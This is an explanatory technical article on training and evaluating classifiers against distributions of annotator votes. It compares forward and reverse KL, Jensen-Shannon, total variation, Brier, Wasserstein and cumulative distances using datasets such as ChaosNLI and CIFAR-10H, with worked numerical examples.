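# Divergence measures for training and evaluating models on human disagreement

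## Why a model might be asked to match disagreement

Supervised machine learning trains a model on examples labelled by people, called annotators, who often disagree. The usual remedy is to train only on the label with the most votes. Since about 2019, a growing number of researchers have instead trained models to predict how the votes divide. This requires a measure of the distance between the predicted and actual distributions of votes, and the choice of measure affects which predictions score best.

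Annotators often disagree in natural language inference, where they read a short passage and a statement and decide whether the statement follows from the passage (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) describes a typical case in which 100 annotators split 62 for entailment, 25 for neutral and 13 for contradiction. The majority label is entailment, as it would be if 98 annotators had chosen entailment or if the split had been 40/35/25. A model trained on majority labels gets the same target in all three cases, and that target pushes it towards full confidence in entailment.

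Each annotator's choice is a vote, and the vote shares for an item, here (0.62, 0.25, 0.13), are its soft label. The soft label estimates the annotator distribution, which is the share of a defined population of annotators who would choose each label for that item. The standard error of the 0.62 is about 0.05 with 100 votes drawn at random from that population, and about 0.22 with five.

A classifier computes a raw score for every label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. This output has the same form as a soft label, so one can compare the two number by number. Whether an output of 0.62 means that 62% of people would choose the label depends on how the model was trained.

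Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the 62/25/13 split has an entropy of 0.91, not far below the maximum of 1.10 for three labels, while a 98/2/0 split has about 0.10. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers, compares a prediction with a target. It is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave each label, weighted by each label's share in the target. For Kohli's item, one model might predict (0.62, 0.25, 0.13), which matches the split exactly, and another (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). Against the majority label, the first model has a loss of 0.48 and the second 0.02. Against the soft label, the losses are 0.91 and 1.76, so the first model has the lower loss.

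### CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI

Most datasets have at most three to five votes per item, which is too few to show the shape of a distribution. Much of the research relies on two exceptions.

CIFAR-10H contains human judgements of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten categories such as cat, dog, ship and truck. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, recruited 2,571 people on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk and collected 511,400 judgements, between 47 and 63 per image. Participants saw each image surrounded by the ten labels and clicked one "as quickly and accurately as possible", with no time limit. About every twentieth trial showed an obvious image as a check, and the researchers excluded the 14 people who scored below 75% on these trials. They chose CIFAR-10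 partly because its images are blurry, since people rarely disagree enough to measure when the photographs are sharp.

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, which includes 100 votes on each of 3,113 three-label items from two older datasets, SNLI and MNLI. A further 1,532 items have only two options and appear less often in later work. Annotators chose whether a statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, and had to pick the best category even if they were uncertain. If 100 people each lean slightly towards entailment, all 100 may vote for it, and the soft label will then show complete agreement without showing that every annotator was unsure.

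Disagreement is also far more common in ChaosNLI than in SNLI or MNLI at large, because Nie and colleagues took only items on which three of the original five annotators had backed the majority label. The extra votes changed the majority label on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. In one item, the passage describes a woman sitting on a bench with headphones on, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the first five annotators called this entailment, but 93 of the next hundred called it neutral.

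Quality control was stricter than for CIFAR-10H. About 40% of applicants failed an entry test of five easy items, and the researchers blocked another 14% whose accuracy on further easy items fell too low. The remaining annotators were about 92% accurate on the easy items, so roughly one vote in twelve was wrong even where nearly everyone agrees on the answer. Some of the 13 votes for contradiction in a 62/25/13 split could well be such mistakes.

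### Mistakes, ambiguous items and differing values

An annotator who votes with the minority may have made a mistake, but may also have read an ambiguous item differently from the others, or understood it the same way and judged it by a different standard.

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to separate mistakes from other disagreement. Four annotators relabelled 500 of the MNLI items in ChaosNLI and wrote an explanation for every label. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without names attached. One item paired a passage saying that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each with the statement that they can cost as much as $5. The annotator who had chosen entailment now rejected that label, as did the other three. On 37.6% of the items, at least one label lost the support of everyone who had proposed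 it. Removing these labels lowered the average from about 1.8 labels per item to 1.5, so some disagreement remained. The 37.6% may slightly overstate how often annotators were careless, because they read each other's reasoning before judging and some may have changed their minds.

ChaosNLI has many items where no vote looks like a mistake. In one, the premise describes a person gliding at sunrise under a huge parachute, and the hypothesis describes the person as "falling to safety". Fifty annotators chose entailment and fifty chose neutral. The premise does not establish whether the glider was ever in danger.

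Annotators' values affect their labels when they judge what is offensive, harmful or better. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, discuss the preference data that developers use to train chatbots, in which annotators choose between two answers and may weigh accuracy, brevity and empathy differently. They cite an analysis of two such datasets that found disagreement on more than 30% of examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error.

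The sensible training target depends on why annotators disagree. If minority votes are mistakes, a model that copies them learns how often annotators err, and the label that careful annotators would settle on is a better target. If the item is ambiguous, the vote shares show how competent readers divide over it. If annotators hold different values, the shares reflect the annotators as much as the item, so a different recruitment policy would produce a different target. A 60/40 split can also come from two groups that are each nearly unanimous, in which case a separate distribution for each group is more informative than the pooled one.

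In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) express this in a statistical model borrowed from survey research. They treat an annotator's tendency to give the correct label as a sum of terms for the true label, the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable habits, and temporary conditions such as fatigue. For subjective tasks, they add a term for how each annotator interprets each item, which allows the correct label to differ between annotators. If item difficulty explains most of the disagreement, they consider a consensus label and an ordinary loss defensible. If stable differences between annotators dominate, they recommend training and evaluating on distributions, preferably conditioned on the annotator or group.

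This is hard to reconcile with much of the soft-label literature, which regards difficult items as the best reason to keep the vote distribution, partly because "difficult" covers two situations. A blurry CIFAR-10 photograph shows either a cat or a dog regardless of how people label it, while the parachute sentence may have no right answer beyond people's judgments. Even for the photograph, a model that sees only the same blurry pixels has reason to spread its probability over both labels.

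Chew and colleagues applied their model to the VariErr data to estimate what determines whether one annotator accepts another's label. On the model's log-odds scale, the standard deviation was 1.08 between judges, 0.97 between items and 0.48 between particular pairings of labeller and judge. They conclude that the task is closer to having individual truths than a single shared one. But there were only four annotators, and items varied almost as much as judges, so the results fit a mixture of the two at least as well. Chew and colleagues also note that two annotators may agree consistently because they share a shortcut rather than an outlook.

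### Are the votes the truth or a noisy reading of it?

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators, as opposed to errors, and sorted methods into those that resolve the variation and those that embrace it. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, hold one of the strongest versions of the embracing position, that when annotators legitimately disagree, the vote distribution is the correct target and not an estimate of a hidden label.

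Peterson and colleagues had argued, more modestly, that a trained model will encounter labels it has not yet seen, so one should minimise its expected loss over those labels. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the label that occurs, this expectation equals the cross-entropy between the true label distribution and the prediction. Training on the majority label is then optimal only if every other label has zero probability. The true distribution for a photograph is unknown, so Peterson and colleagues use human votes as the best available estimate.

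The distributions are reproducible, which supports the case for matching them. Nie and colleagues had a separate panel of 100 people label random samples of 200 items. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two panels, which is zero when two distributions match, was about 0.04. The best of nine language models, all trained on ordinary single labels, had a divergence of 0.47 from the votes on the SNLI items and 0.67 on the MNLI items. Random carelessness would partly average out over 100 people, but a mistake caused by an item's wording would recur in every panel. Reproducibility therefore shows that the votes measure something stable, which could still include shared error.

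The opposing tradition goes back to work on medical records. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often each observer errs when the patient's true answer is unavailable. The model assumes that every item has one true category and that each observer has their own probabilities of reporting each category given the true one. An iterative procedure estimates these probabilities and the true categories together.

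Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which category 1 makes up 20% of items and category 2 makes up 80%. Two annotators label an item category 1 and a third labels it category 2. The first two are mediocre. They correctly label 75% and 65% of true category 1 items, but also give that label to 40% and 30% of true category 2 items. The third is good, correctly labeling 80% of true category 2 items and mislabeling only 10% of true category 1 items. Multiplying each category's share of items by the probabilities of the three votes gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 for category 1 and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768 for category 2. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives category 1 a probability of 0.11, although two of the three annotators chose it.

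If there is one right answer, the case for this method is strong, because annotators differ in skill and a raw vote share gives a random clicker as much weight as an expert. The method is still used to merge annotators' votes, for example in *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark for models that process sound and video.

Reducing ratings to a single answer causes problems when no single answer exists. Kohli ran the Dawid-Skene procedure, which assumes each item has one hidden true label, on two sets of content-safety ratings. It gave more than 99% probability to one label on 92% of the items in one set and 98% in the other. The fitted model estimated that annotators recognised truly safe items as safe only 50 to 61% of the time, so it treated considered dissent from the majority as annotator error. Kohli's comparison cannot settle whether that treatment is wrong, because it measured distance from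 the raw vote shares. Kohli acknowledges that someone who believes in a hidden true label would not accept those shares as the standard.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) argue in *NUTMEG* that methods that recover one label erase the views of groups who systematically see things differently, while methods that train on all votes give too much weight to careless ones. Their model assumes one true label per group of annotators and treats any vote that differs from the annotator's group label as a guess. In simulations with an 80/20 split between two groups and five votes per item, NUTMEG recovered the minority's labels much better than Dawid-Skene and similar methods as the groups diverged. This is a favourable test because the simulated annotators behaved exactly as the model assumes. The method also requires each annotator's group to be known, and it cannot represent items like the parachute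 sentence, on which members of the same group may reasonably disagree.

Vote counts alone do not settle the dispute for any dataset, because a 25% share for "neutral" looks the same whether it came from inattention, a second interpretation of the text or a different standard. Telling these causes apart requires additional data, such as repeated judgements, written reasons or records of who cast which vote, but ChaosNLI provides only the counts.

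### Training loss, evaluation metric and calibration test

Researchers who agree that the soft label is the right target still have to choose a training loss, an evaluation metric and a calibration test, and papers often treat these as one decision. The training loss is the function that the optimiser minimises. The evaluation metric scores the finished model on new items. A calibration test measures whether the model's probabilities match how often it is correct over many predictions, for example whether labels it gives 70% are correct 70% of the time. Each of the three can use the majority label or the soft label as its reference, and they need not use the same one.

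Singh and colleagues train with cross-entropy against the soft label and evaluate with Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a given item, these differ only by the entropy of the votes, which doesn't depend on the model, so the evaluation repeats the training objective on new items. This fairly tests whether the model learned its task, but it favors the soft-label model over one trained on majority labels. Kohli uses the same pair and says so, but adds measures that none of the models was trained on, including entropy correlation, which measures whether the model is more uncertain on items where people disagree more.

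The opposite mismatch is more common. Plank found that most papers with new methods for learning from disagreement still scored them by accuracy on a single correct label. Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) surveyed and compared such methods in *Learning from Disagreement* and found that the ranking of the methods depended critically on the form of evaluation. In Nie and colleagues' results, for example, DistilBERT had the lowest accuracy of the nine models on both the SNLI and the MNLI items, but the best Kullback-Leibler score on both.

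Calibration causes the most confusion. The usual test compares a model's confidence in its top label with how often that label matches the majority label. Suppose 100 items all split 62/25/13 and a model predicts exactly those shares for each one. Its top label always matches the majority label, so its accuracy is 100% and its confidence is 62%, a gap of 38 percentage points that counts as underconfidence. If the prediction is instead checked against the vote of a randomly chosen annotator, the gap is zero. In Kohli's experiments, the model trained on soft labels had a larger calibration error, measured against majority labels, than the one trained on majority labels (0.098 vs. 0.036), although it was closer to the human votes on every distributional measure.

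## What KL, Jensen-Shannon, Wasserstein and related measures calculate

Work on annotator disagreement mostly uses seven measures to compare a model's prediction with the votes. All seven are zero when the prediction matches the votes exactly and positive otherwise, so the same prediction is best under each of them. They weigh kinds of error differently, which matters because no model matches the votes on every item.

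In the table below, pᵢ is the share of annotators who chose label i, qᵢ is the probability the model gives that label, and K is the number of labels. Pₖ and Qₖ are the running totals of p and q over labels 1 to k, which only make sense when the labels have an order, as on a rating scale. Logarithms are natural, so the first three measures are in nats. The last column gives the slope of each measure with respect to one predicted probability, qⱼ.

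| Measure | Formula | Range | Symmetric | Slope in qⱼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) | 0 to ∞ | no | −pⱼ/qⱼ |
| Reverse KL | Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) | 0 to ∞ | no | ln(qⱼ/pⱼ) + 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ), where m = ½(p + q) | 0 to ln 2 (0.693) | yes | ½ ln(qⱼ/mⱼ) |
| Total variation | 1 − Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ) | 0 to 1 | yes | ½ if qⱼ > pⱼ, −½ if qⱼ < pⱼ |
| Brier score | Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² | 0 to 2 | yes | 2(qⱼ − pⱼ) |
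| Wasserstein-1 | least total of mass × distance that turns q into p | 0 to the largest distance between labels | yes | for labels one step apart: how many k from j to K−1 have Qₖ > Pₖ, minus how many have Qₖ < Pₖ |
| Squared cumulative distance | Σ (Qₖ − Pₖ)² | 0 to K − 1 | yes | 2 Σ (Qₖ − Pₖ) over k ≥ j |

### Measures built on logarithms

Forward KL averages the logarithm of pᵢ/qᵢ over the labels, weighting each label by its share of the votes. It equals soft-label cross-entropy minus the entropy of the votes, so the prediction (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for the 62/25/13 item has a forward KL of 1.76 − 0.91, or 0.85 nats. Forward KL has no upper limit, but it grows slowly. If 10% of annotators chose a label, each further tenfold cut in its predicted probability adds about 0.23 nats.

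Reverse KL weights the log ratios by the model's probabilities instead. It is infinite if the model gives any probability to a label that nobody chose, as *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) points out in a study of distillation, where a small model learns to copy a larger one's output probabilities. This rarely matters in distillation, because the target comes from another softmax and has no zeros, but vote counts often have them. Since a softmax never outputs exactly zero, every possible prediction for an item with a 98/2/0 vote split has an infinite reverse KL. Replacing the zero with a small number makes the score finite, but the score then depends on the number chosen. If the model gives the unchosen label 0.01, that label contributes 0.023 nats with a replacement of 0.001 and 0.092 nats with a replacement of 0.000001.

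Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids infinities by comparing both distributions with their midpoint m. Each mᵢ is at least half of pᵢ and half of qᵢ, so neither pᵢ/mᵢ nor qᵢ/mᵢ can exceed two, and the divergence cannot exceed ln 2. When the target is a single label, the divergence depends only on the probability the model gave that label. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, note that it then increases with cross-entropy, so both measures rank predictions for an item in the same order. The rankings can differ when the target is a soft label.

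*Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Englesson and Azizpour, 2021) proposes a version of the Jensen-Shannon divergence as a loss for datasets with wrong labels. It has an adjustable weight that moves it between cross-entropy and mean absolute error. A bounded loss limits how much one wrong label can affect training. This is useful if dissenting votes are mistakes, but it also reduces the influence of dissenting votes that are right.

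### Measures built on differences

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, which equals the amount of probability assigned to the wrong labels. One minus total variation is their overlap, which Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues call soft accuracy in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (2025). They like it because it is easy to interpret. A soft accuracy of 70% means the model predicted 70% of the judgement distribution correctly.

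They also use it to criticise Jensen-Shannon divergence. If annotators split 0.5/0.5 and a model predicts 0.2/0.8, soft accuracy is 0.7, while one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence (using base-2 logarithms, which make the maximum 1) is 0.93. They consider 0.93 misleading for such a skewed prediction. The gap arises mainly because Jensen-Shannon divergence shrinks with the square of the error near a match. Halving the error cuts the divergence to about a quarter, so even sizeable errors produce small divergences. A reader who knows this can still use the score to compare models.

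The Brier score squares the differences, so one miss of 0.2 counts as much as four of 0.1. It is better known as a score for a single outcome, with a one in place of pᵢ for the label that occurred and zeros elsewhere. Averaging this single-outcome score over the annotators' votes gives Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² plus 1 − Σ pᵢ², where the second part does not depend on the model. Cross-entropy likewise equals forward KL plus a term that does not depend on the model. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general construction. The divergence for a scoring rule is the expected score a forecaster loses by reporting something other than the true distribution. For the logarithmic score, this is KL divergence.

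### How each measure changes the logits

An optimiser changes the model's weights, and through them the raw scores that enter the softmax, called logits and written zⱼ. Raising one logit raises its own label's probability and lowers all the others:

∂qᵢ/∂zⱼ = qᵢ(1[i = j] − qⱼ),

where 1[i = j] is one if i and j are the same label and zero otherwise. Write gᵢ for the slope in the last column of the table. By the chain rule, the gradient of any of the measures with respect to a logit is

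Σᵢ gᵢqᵢ(1[i = j] − qⱼ) = qⱼ(gⱼ − Σᵢ qᵢgᵢ).

For forward KL, gᵢ is −pᵢ/qᵢ, so each product qᵢgᵢ is −pᵢ and they sum to −1. The gradient becomes qⱼ(−pⱼ/qⱼ + 1), which is **qⱼ − pⱼ**. For the 62/25/13 item and the prediction (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), this gives 0.36, −0.24 and −0.12. The optimiser moves against the gradient, so it lowers the logit for entailment and raises the other two, with the larger increase for neutral.

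The general formula has a factor qⱼ in front, which makes the gradient small for any label the model gives a probability near zero. Forward KL is an exception because its slope contains 1/qⱼ, which cancels the factor. *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models* (2026) shows that as a label's predicted probability goes to zero, the forward KL gradient approaches minus the target share, while the reverse KL gradient vanishes. The gradient also vanishes for the other five measures, because their slopes are either bounded or grow only logarithmically, too slowly to offset qⱼ.

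### When one annotator in ten disagrees

Suppose 90% of annotators choose one label and 10% choose another. One model predicts 0.999/0.001, nearly ruling out the minority label, and another predicts 0.8/0.2, doubling its share. The last two columns of this table give the gradient for the minority label's logit. A negative gradient means the optimiser raises that logit.

| Measure | Value at 0.999/0.001 | Value at 0.8/0.2 | Gradient at 0.999/0.001 | Gradient at 0.8/0.2 |
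|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.367 | 0.037 | −0.099 | 0.100 |
| Reverse KL | 0.100 | 0.044 | −0.0047 | 0.130 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.033 | 0.010 | −0.0020 | 0.028 |
| Total variation | 0.099 | 0.100 | −0.0010 | 0.160 |
| Brier score | 0.0196 | 0.0200 | −0.0004 | 0.064 |

If annotators split 0.9/0.1 between two labels, predictions of 0.8/0.2 and 0.999/0.001 are almost equally good by total variation and Brier score, with the near-certain prediction very slightly ahead. Its forward KL, however, is ten times higher. Nearly all of the difference comes from the minority label, whose predicted share is a hundred times too small. That label adds 0.1 × ln 100 = 0.46 nats, and the majority label offsets only 0.09. If the minority label means "dangerous" and a system flags everything above 5%, the 0.8/0.2 model flags the item and the near-certain one misses it.

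Jensen-Shannon divergence is in between, but its upper bound makes it rather insensitive to how little probability a model gives a small minority. Cutting the minority label's predicted probability from 0.001 to zero raises the divergence only from 0.033 to 0.036, while forward KL becomes infinite. A prediction of 0.7/0.3 has a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.032, about the same as that of the near-certain prediction, although its forward KL is only 0.116. Papers also use different conventions. The 0.033 becomes 0.048 with base-2 logarithms, and the square root of that, 0.22, is what some papers report as the Jensen-Shannon distance.

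Forward KL is sensitive to small vote shares, including those that come from carelessness, so it is not automatically the better choice. In ChaosNLI, roughly one vote in twelve was wrong even on easy items. If 8 of 100 annotators misclick on an item with an obvious answer, a model that gives the right label a probability of 0.999 has a forward KL of 0.275 but a total variation of 0.079.

The choice of measure matters even more for training. Under forward KL, the optimiser corrects both predictions about equally strongly. Under total variation, it corrects the near-certain prediction 160 times more weakly than the cautious one, so an overconfident model will recover slowly. Close to the target, total variation's corrections can be too strong, because its slope is the same for a small error as for a large one. At 0.89/0.11 the gradient is still 0.098, so an optimiser with a fixed step size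 tends to overshoot.

A low forward KL guarantees a low total variation, because total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence (Pinsker's inequality). *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, uses this result. If the forward KL is 0.02, for example, no label's predicted probability is off by more than 0.10. Total variation can still be low when forward KL is high, as the near-certain prediction shows.

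When a prediction q is close to the vote shares p, forward KL is approximately ½ Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ, as Amos showed in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026). Reverse KL has the same approximation and Jensen-Shannon divergence is about a quarter of it, so the three nearly agree on which of two good predictions is better. Dividing by pᵢ makes a miss of one percentage point count 25 times as much on a label with 2% of the votes as on a label with 50%, whereas the Brier score counts the two misses equally.

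### Does reverse KL favour a single label?

Singh and colleagues chose forward KL partly because they believed that reverse KL leads a model to predict one label. For votes of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), reverse KL reaches its minimum of zero when the model predicts those same proportions, but they mistakenly write that it is lowest at (1, 0, 0). Only the first label contributes there, and reverse KL is ln(1/0.6), or 0.511 nats. Halfway between the two predictions, at (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), it is 0.092 nats.

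The claim is also false for any other vote shares. Adding pᵢ − qᵢ to each term of reverse KL doesn't change the total, because both distributions sum to one. If sᵢ = ln(qᵢ/pᵢ), each term becomes qᵢ(e^(−sᵢ) − 1 + sᵢ). Since eˣ is never less than 1 + x, no term is negative, and reverse KL is zero only if the prediction equals the votes.

Reverse KL penalizes a model that collapses to one mode of the target distribution. A label that the model gives zero probability adds nothing to the sum, but its probability goes to other labels, and the terms for labels that receive too much increase the divergence. *TMPO* mistakenly concludes from the zero term that a model can collapse to one mode "without penalty".

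Reverse KL favours one mode (peak) of the target when the model can't represent the whole target. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, works out the extreme case in which the model must choose one component of a mixture, where reverse KL equals minus the logarithm of that component's weight. For a target of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), this gives 0.511, 1.204 and 2.303 for the three choices. The best prediction is therefore (1, 0, 0) if the model can only output a single label with certainty, but a softmax classifier can spread probability across the labels.

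Singh and colleagues cite *Divergence measures and message passing* (Minka, 2005), whose examples all restrict the form of the approximation. In one, x is 0 with probability ¼ and 1 with probability ¾, and y always equals x, but the approximation has to treat x and y as independent. Minimizing forward KL gives each variable the correct probabilities, but assigns a total probability of 3/8 to combinations in which x and y differ, which never happen. Minimizing reverse KL avoids these combinations by putting all the probability on x = y = 1. Minka also states that KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

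A classifier can be restricted in a milder way, because it uses the same weights for every item. Suppose a model cannot tell two items apart, and annotators split 0.99/0.01 on one and 0.5/0.5 on the other. The single prediction that minimizes total forward KL is the average, 0.745/0.255. The one that minimizes total reverse KL is the geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one, which is about 0.91/0.09. Reverse KL therefore leans towards the majority label here but still leaves some probability on the other label.

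Slow training can also look like collapse, because a model that starts out near-certain may still be near-certain when training stops. In the minority example, the reverse KL gradient at 0.999/0.001 was about a twentieth of the forward KL gradient. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives this vanishing gradient and describes it as a statement about the rate of optimisation, "not a claim that reverse KL has a different optimum".

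Singh and colleagues trained and evaluated with forward KL, so the error does not affect their results, but it weakens their argument that only forward KL is consistent with treating the vote distribution as the target. The better reasons to prefer it over reverse KL are that it stays finite when nobody chose a label and that its gradient does not shrink toward zero when a model is confidently wrong.

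### Labels with an order

The KL divergences, Jensen-Shannon divergence, total variation and the Brier score all ignore which labels are close to each other. *Squared Earth Mover's Distance-based Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks* (Hou, Yu and Samaras, 2016) illustrates this with a photograph of an adult. Two models both give "adult" a probability of 0.1, but one gives its highest probability to "teen" and the other to "baby". Cross-entropy against the correct label is the same for both.

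Forward KL and total variation ignore the order of the categories in a soft label. Suppose annotators split (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) across mild, moderate and severe. One model predicts (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and another predicts (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Forward KL is 0.7 × ln 8, or 1.456 nats, for both models, and total variation is 0.7 for both, even though the second prediction is further from the annotators' labels on the severity scale.

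Wasserstein-1 captures the difference. *Learning with a Wasserstein Loss* (Frogner, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) defines it through transport plans. A transport plan specifies how much probability to move between each pair of labels to turn the prediction into the target. Multiplying the amount moved by the distance and summing over all moves gives the plan's total, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest total any plan can achieve. If neighbouring labels are one step apart, correcting the "moderate" prediction means moving 0.7 of the probability by one step, so its Wasserstein distance is 0.7. The "severe" prediction needs the same 0.7 moved by two steps, so its distance is 1.4.

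Finding the optimal plan generally requires solving a linear program, and Frogner and colleagues use a faster approximation for training. Equally spaced labels on a line need neither, because the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' running totals. The votes have running totals of 0.8 and 0.9, and the "severe" prediction has 0.1 and 0.2. Each pair differs by 0.7, so the distance is again 1.4.

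Squared cumulative distance squares these differences before adding them, giving 0.49 for the "moderate" prediction and 0.98 for the "severe" one. Hou and colleagues call it the squared earth mover's distance, which is confusing because "earth mover's distance" is another name for Wasserstein distance, and squaring the Wasserstein-1 values would give 0.49 and 1.96. Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017), in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, call it the Cramér distance and show that it belongs to a separate family, which matches the Wasserstein family only when the exponent is 1, so that nothing is squared.

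Squaring the differences between cumulative distributions changes how much an extreme minority counts. Suppose 90% of annotators rate an item 1 on a five-point scale and 10% rate it 5. A model that puts all its probability on 1 differs from the annotators' cumulative distribution by 0.1 at four points on the scale, so its Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.4. A second model correctly puts 10% on 5 but moves 40 percentage points from 1 to 2, and its Wasserstein-1 distance is also 0.4. The squared cumulative distance is 0.04 for the first model and 0.16 for the second, so it favors the model that gives the minority's rating no probability.

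When annotators form two camps, Wasserstein-1 can give the same score to a prediction within one camp and a prediction between them that matches nobody. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which models predict annotators' disagreement. In one dataset, four annotators rate how closely two questions paraphrase each other, from −5 to 5. They gave "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" ratings of −3, −1, 4 and 5. A prediction that puts all its probability on 4 has a Wasserstein-1 distance of 3.25 from these ratings, and so does one that puts it all on 1, which nobody chose.

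### Where the distances between labels come from

Computing a Wasserstein distance requires first choosing a distance between each pair of labels. If every pair of different labels is one unit apart, Wasserstein-1 equals total variation, so anything it adds to total variation comes from the chosen distances. Frogner and colleagues showed how this choice affects a model trained on handwritten digits. They set the distance between two digits to their numerical difference raised to some power. When the power was near zero, all wrong digits were about equally bad, and the model put nearly all its probability on the right one. As the power rose, the model spread its probability over numerically neighbouring digits. These distances were deliberately artificial, since a 7 looks no more like an 8 than like a 1.

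A rating scale sets the order of its labels, but the distances between them are usually a convention. Leonardelli and colleagues use the difference between label positions, so the step from −1 to 0 on the paraphrase scale is as large as the step from 4 to 5. *Unimodal-uniform Constrained Wasserstein Training for Medical Diagnosis* (2019) allows any increasing function of that difference. With squared distances, the "moderate" and "severe" predictions would score 0.7 and 2.6 instead of 0.7 and 1.4.

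The spacing between categories can also change which model has the smaller Wasserstein distance. Suppose annotators split (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) over mild, moderate and severe. Model A predicts (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), which shifts 0.3 from moderate to mild. Model B predicts (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), which shifts 0.2 from moderate to severe. With equal steps of 1 between categories, the distances are 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B, so B is closer. If the step from moderate to severe is twice as large as the other, B's distance doubles to 0.4 and A is closer. When two models are this close, their ranking is worth checking under a different spacing.

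When labels have no order, there is often no good basis for setting distances between them. An annotator who chooses neutral may simply think that the passage doesn't settle the matter, which is not a weak form of entailment or contradiction, so neutral may not belong halfway between them. For their inference dataset, Leonardelli and colleagues use Manhattan distance, which needs no distances between labels. For image categories, a cat is plausibly closer to a dog than to a ship, and such distances can be estimated. Frogner and colleagues took distances between photo tags from word embeddings, which represent words as points so that words used in similar contexts are close together. Hou and colleagues estimated distances from the internal features of the network they were training. That makes the measure partly circular, because labels that the network represents similarly become close, and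 confusing them is then penalized less.

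## Theory: what each loss learns from only a few votes

When the annotator distribution is fully known, all seven measures have the same best prediction. But most training sets have only a few votes per item, and a network gives similar predictions for inputs it represents similarly. For a group of such items, training favours the single prediction with the lowest average distance from their many different soft labels, and that prediction depends on the loss.

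Suppose 1,000 comments look alike to a model, 10% of people would object to any one of them, and five annotators rate each comment. Five votes only allow shares of 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, so no comment's soft label can equal the true 10%. A model trained with forward KL or the Brier score still learns to predict 10% objections, while a model trained with total variation learns to predict 0%.

### Strictly proper scoring rules

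A scoring rule gives a prediction a penalty that depends on the outcome, which here is one annotator's vote. Write S(q, y) for the penalty when the prediction is q and the vote is y. If votes come from the distribution p, the average penalty is

S(q, p) = Σ pᵧ S(q, y).

The rule is proper if S(p, p) ≤ S(q, p) for every p and q, meaning that no prediction does better on average than the true distribution. It is strictly proper if every other prediction does worse. Gneiting and Raftery use the same definition, but with rewards instead of penalties. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

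They also state a version that applies to training. A rule is strictly proper exactly when its average penalty, over items and votes together, is lowest for a model that gives the true distribution of votes for each input. Learning such a model requires only one vote per item, if there are enough items.

Some natural-looking rules fail this test. The linear score, discussed by Gneiting and Raftery, is the probability a prediction gave to the outcome. If votes come from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), predicting those shares scores 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46 on average, but predicting (1, 0, 0) scores 0.60. The linear score is the same as soft accuracy measured against a single vote, so total variation has the same flaw. Ordinary accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. In this example, it averages 0.60 for every prediction that ranks the first label highest, from (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) to (1, 0, 0).

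### Single votes on a three-point scale

Suppose the labels are mild, moderate and severe, spaced one step apart, and each item has one vote drawn from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The table gives the average loss for two predictions, along with the prediction that minimizes it.

| Loss | Average at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | Average at (1, 0, 0) | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.90 | infinite | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
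| Brier score | 0.54 | 0.80 | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
| Squared cumulative distance | 0.33 | 0.50 | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.254 | 0.277 | about (0.76, 0.23, 0.01) |
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.66 | 0.50 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Total variation | 0.54 | 0.40 | (1, 0, 0) |

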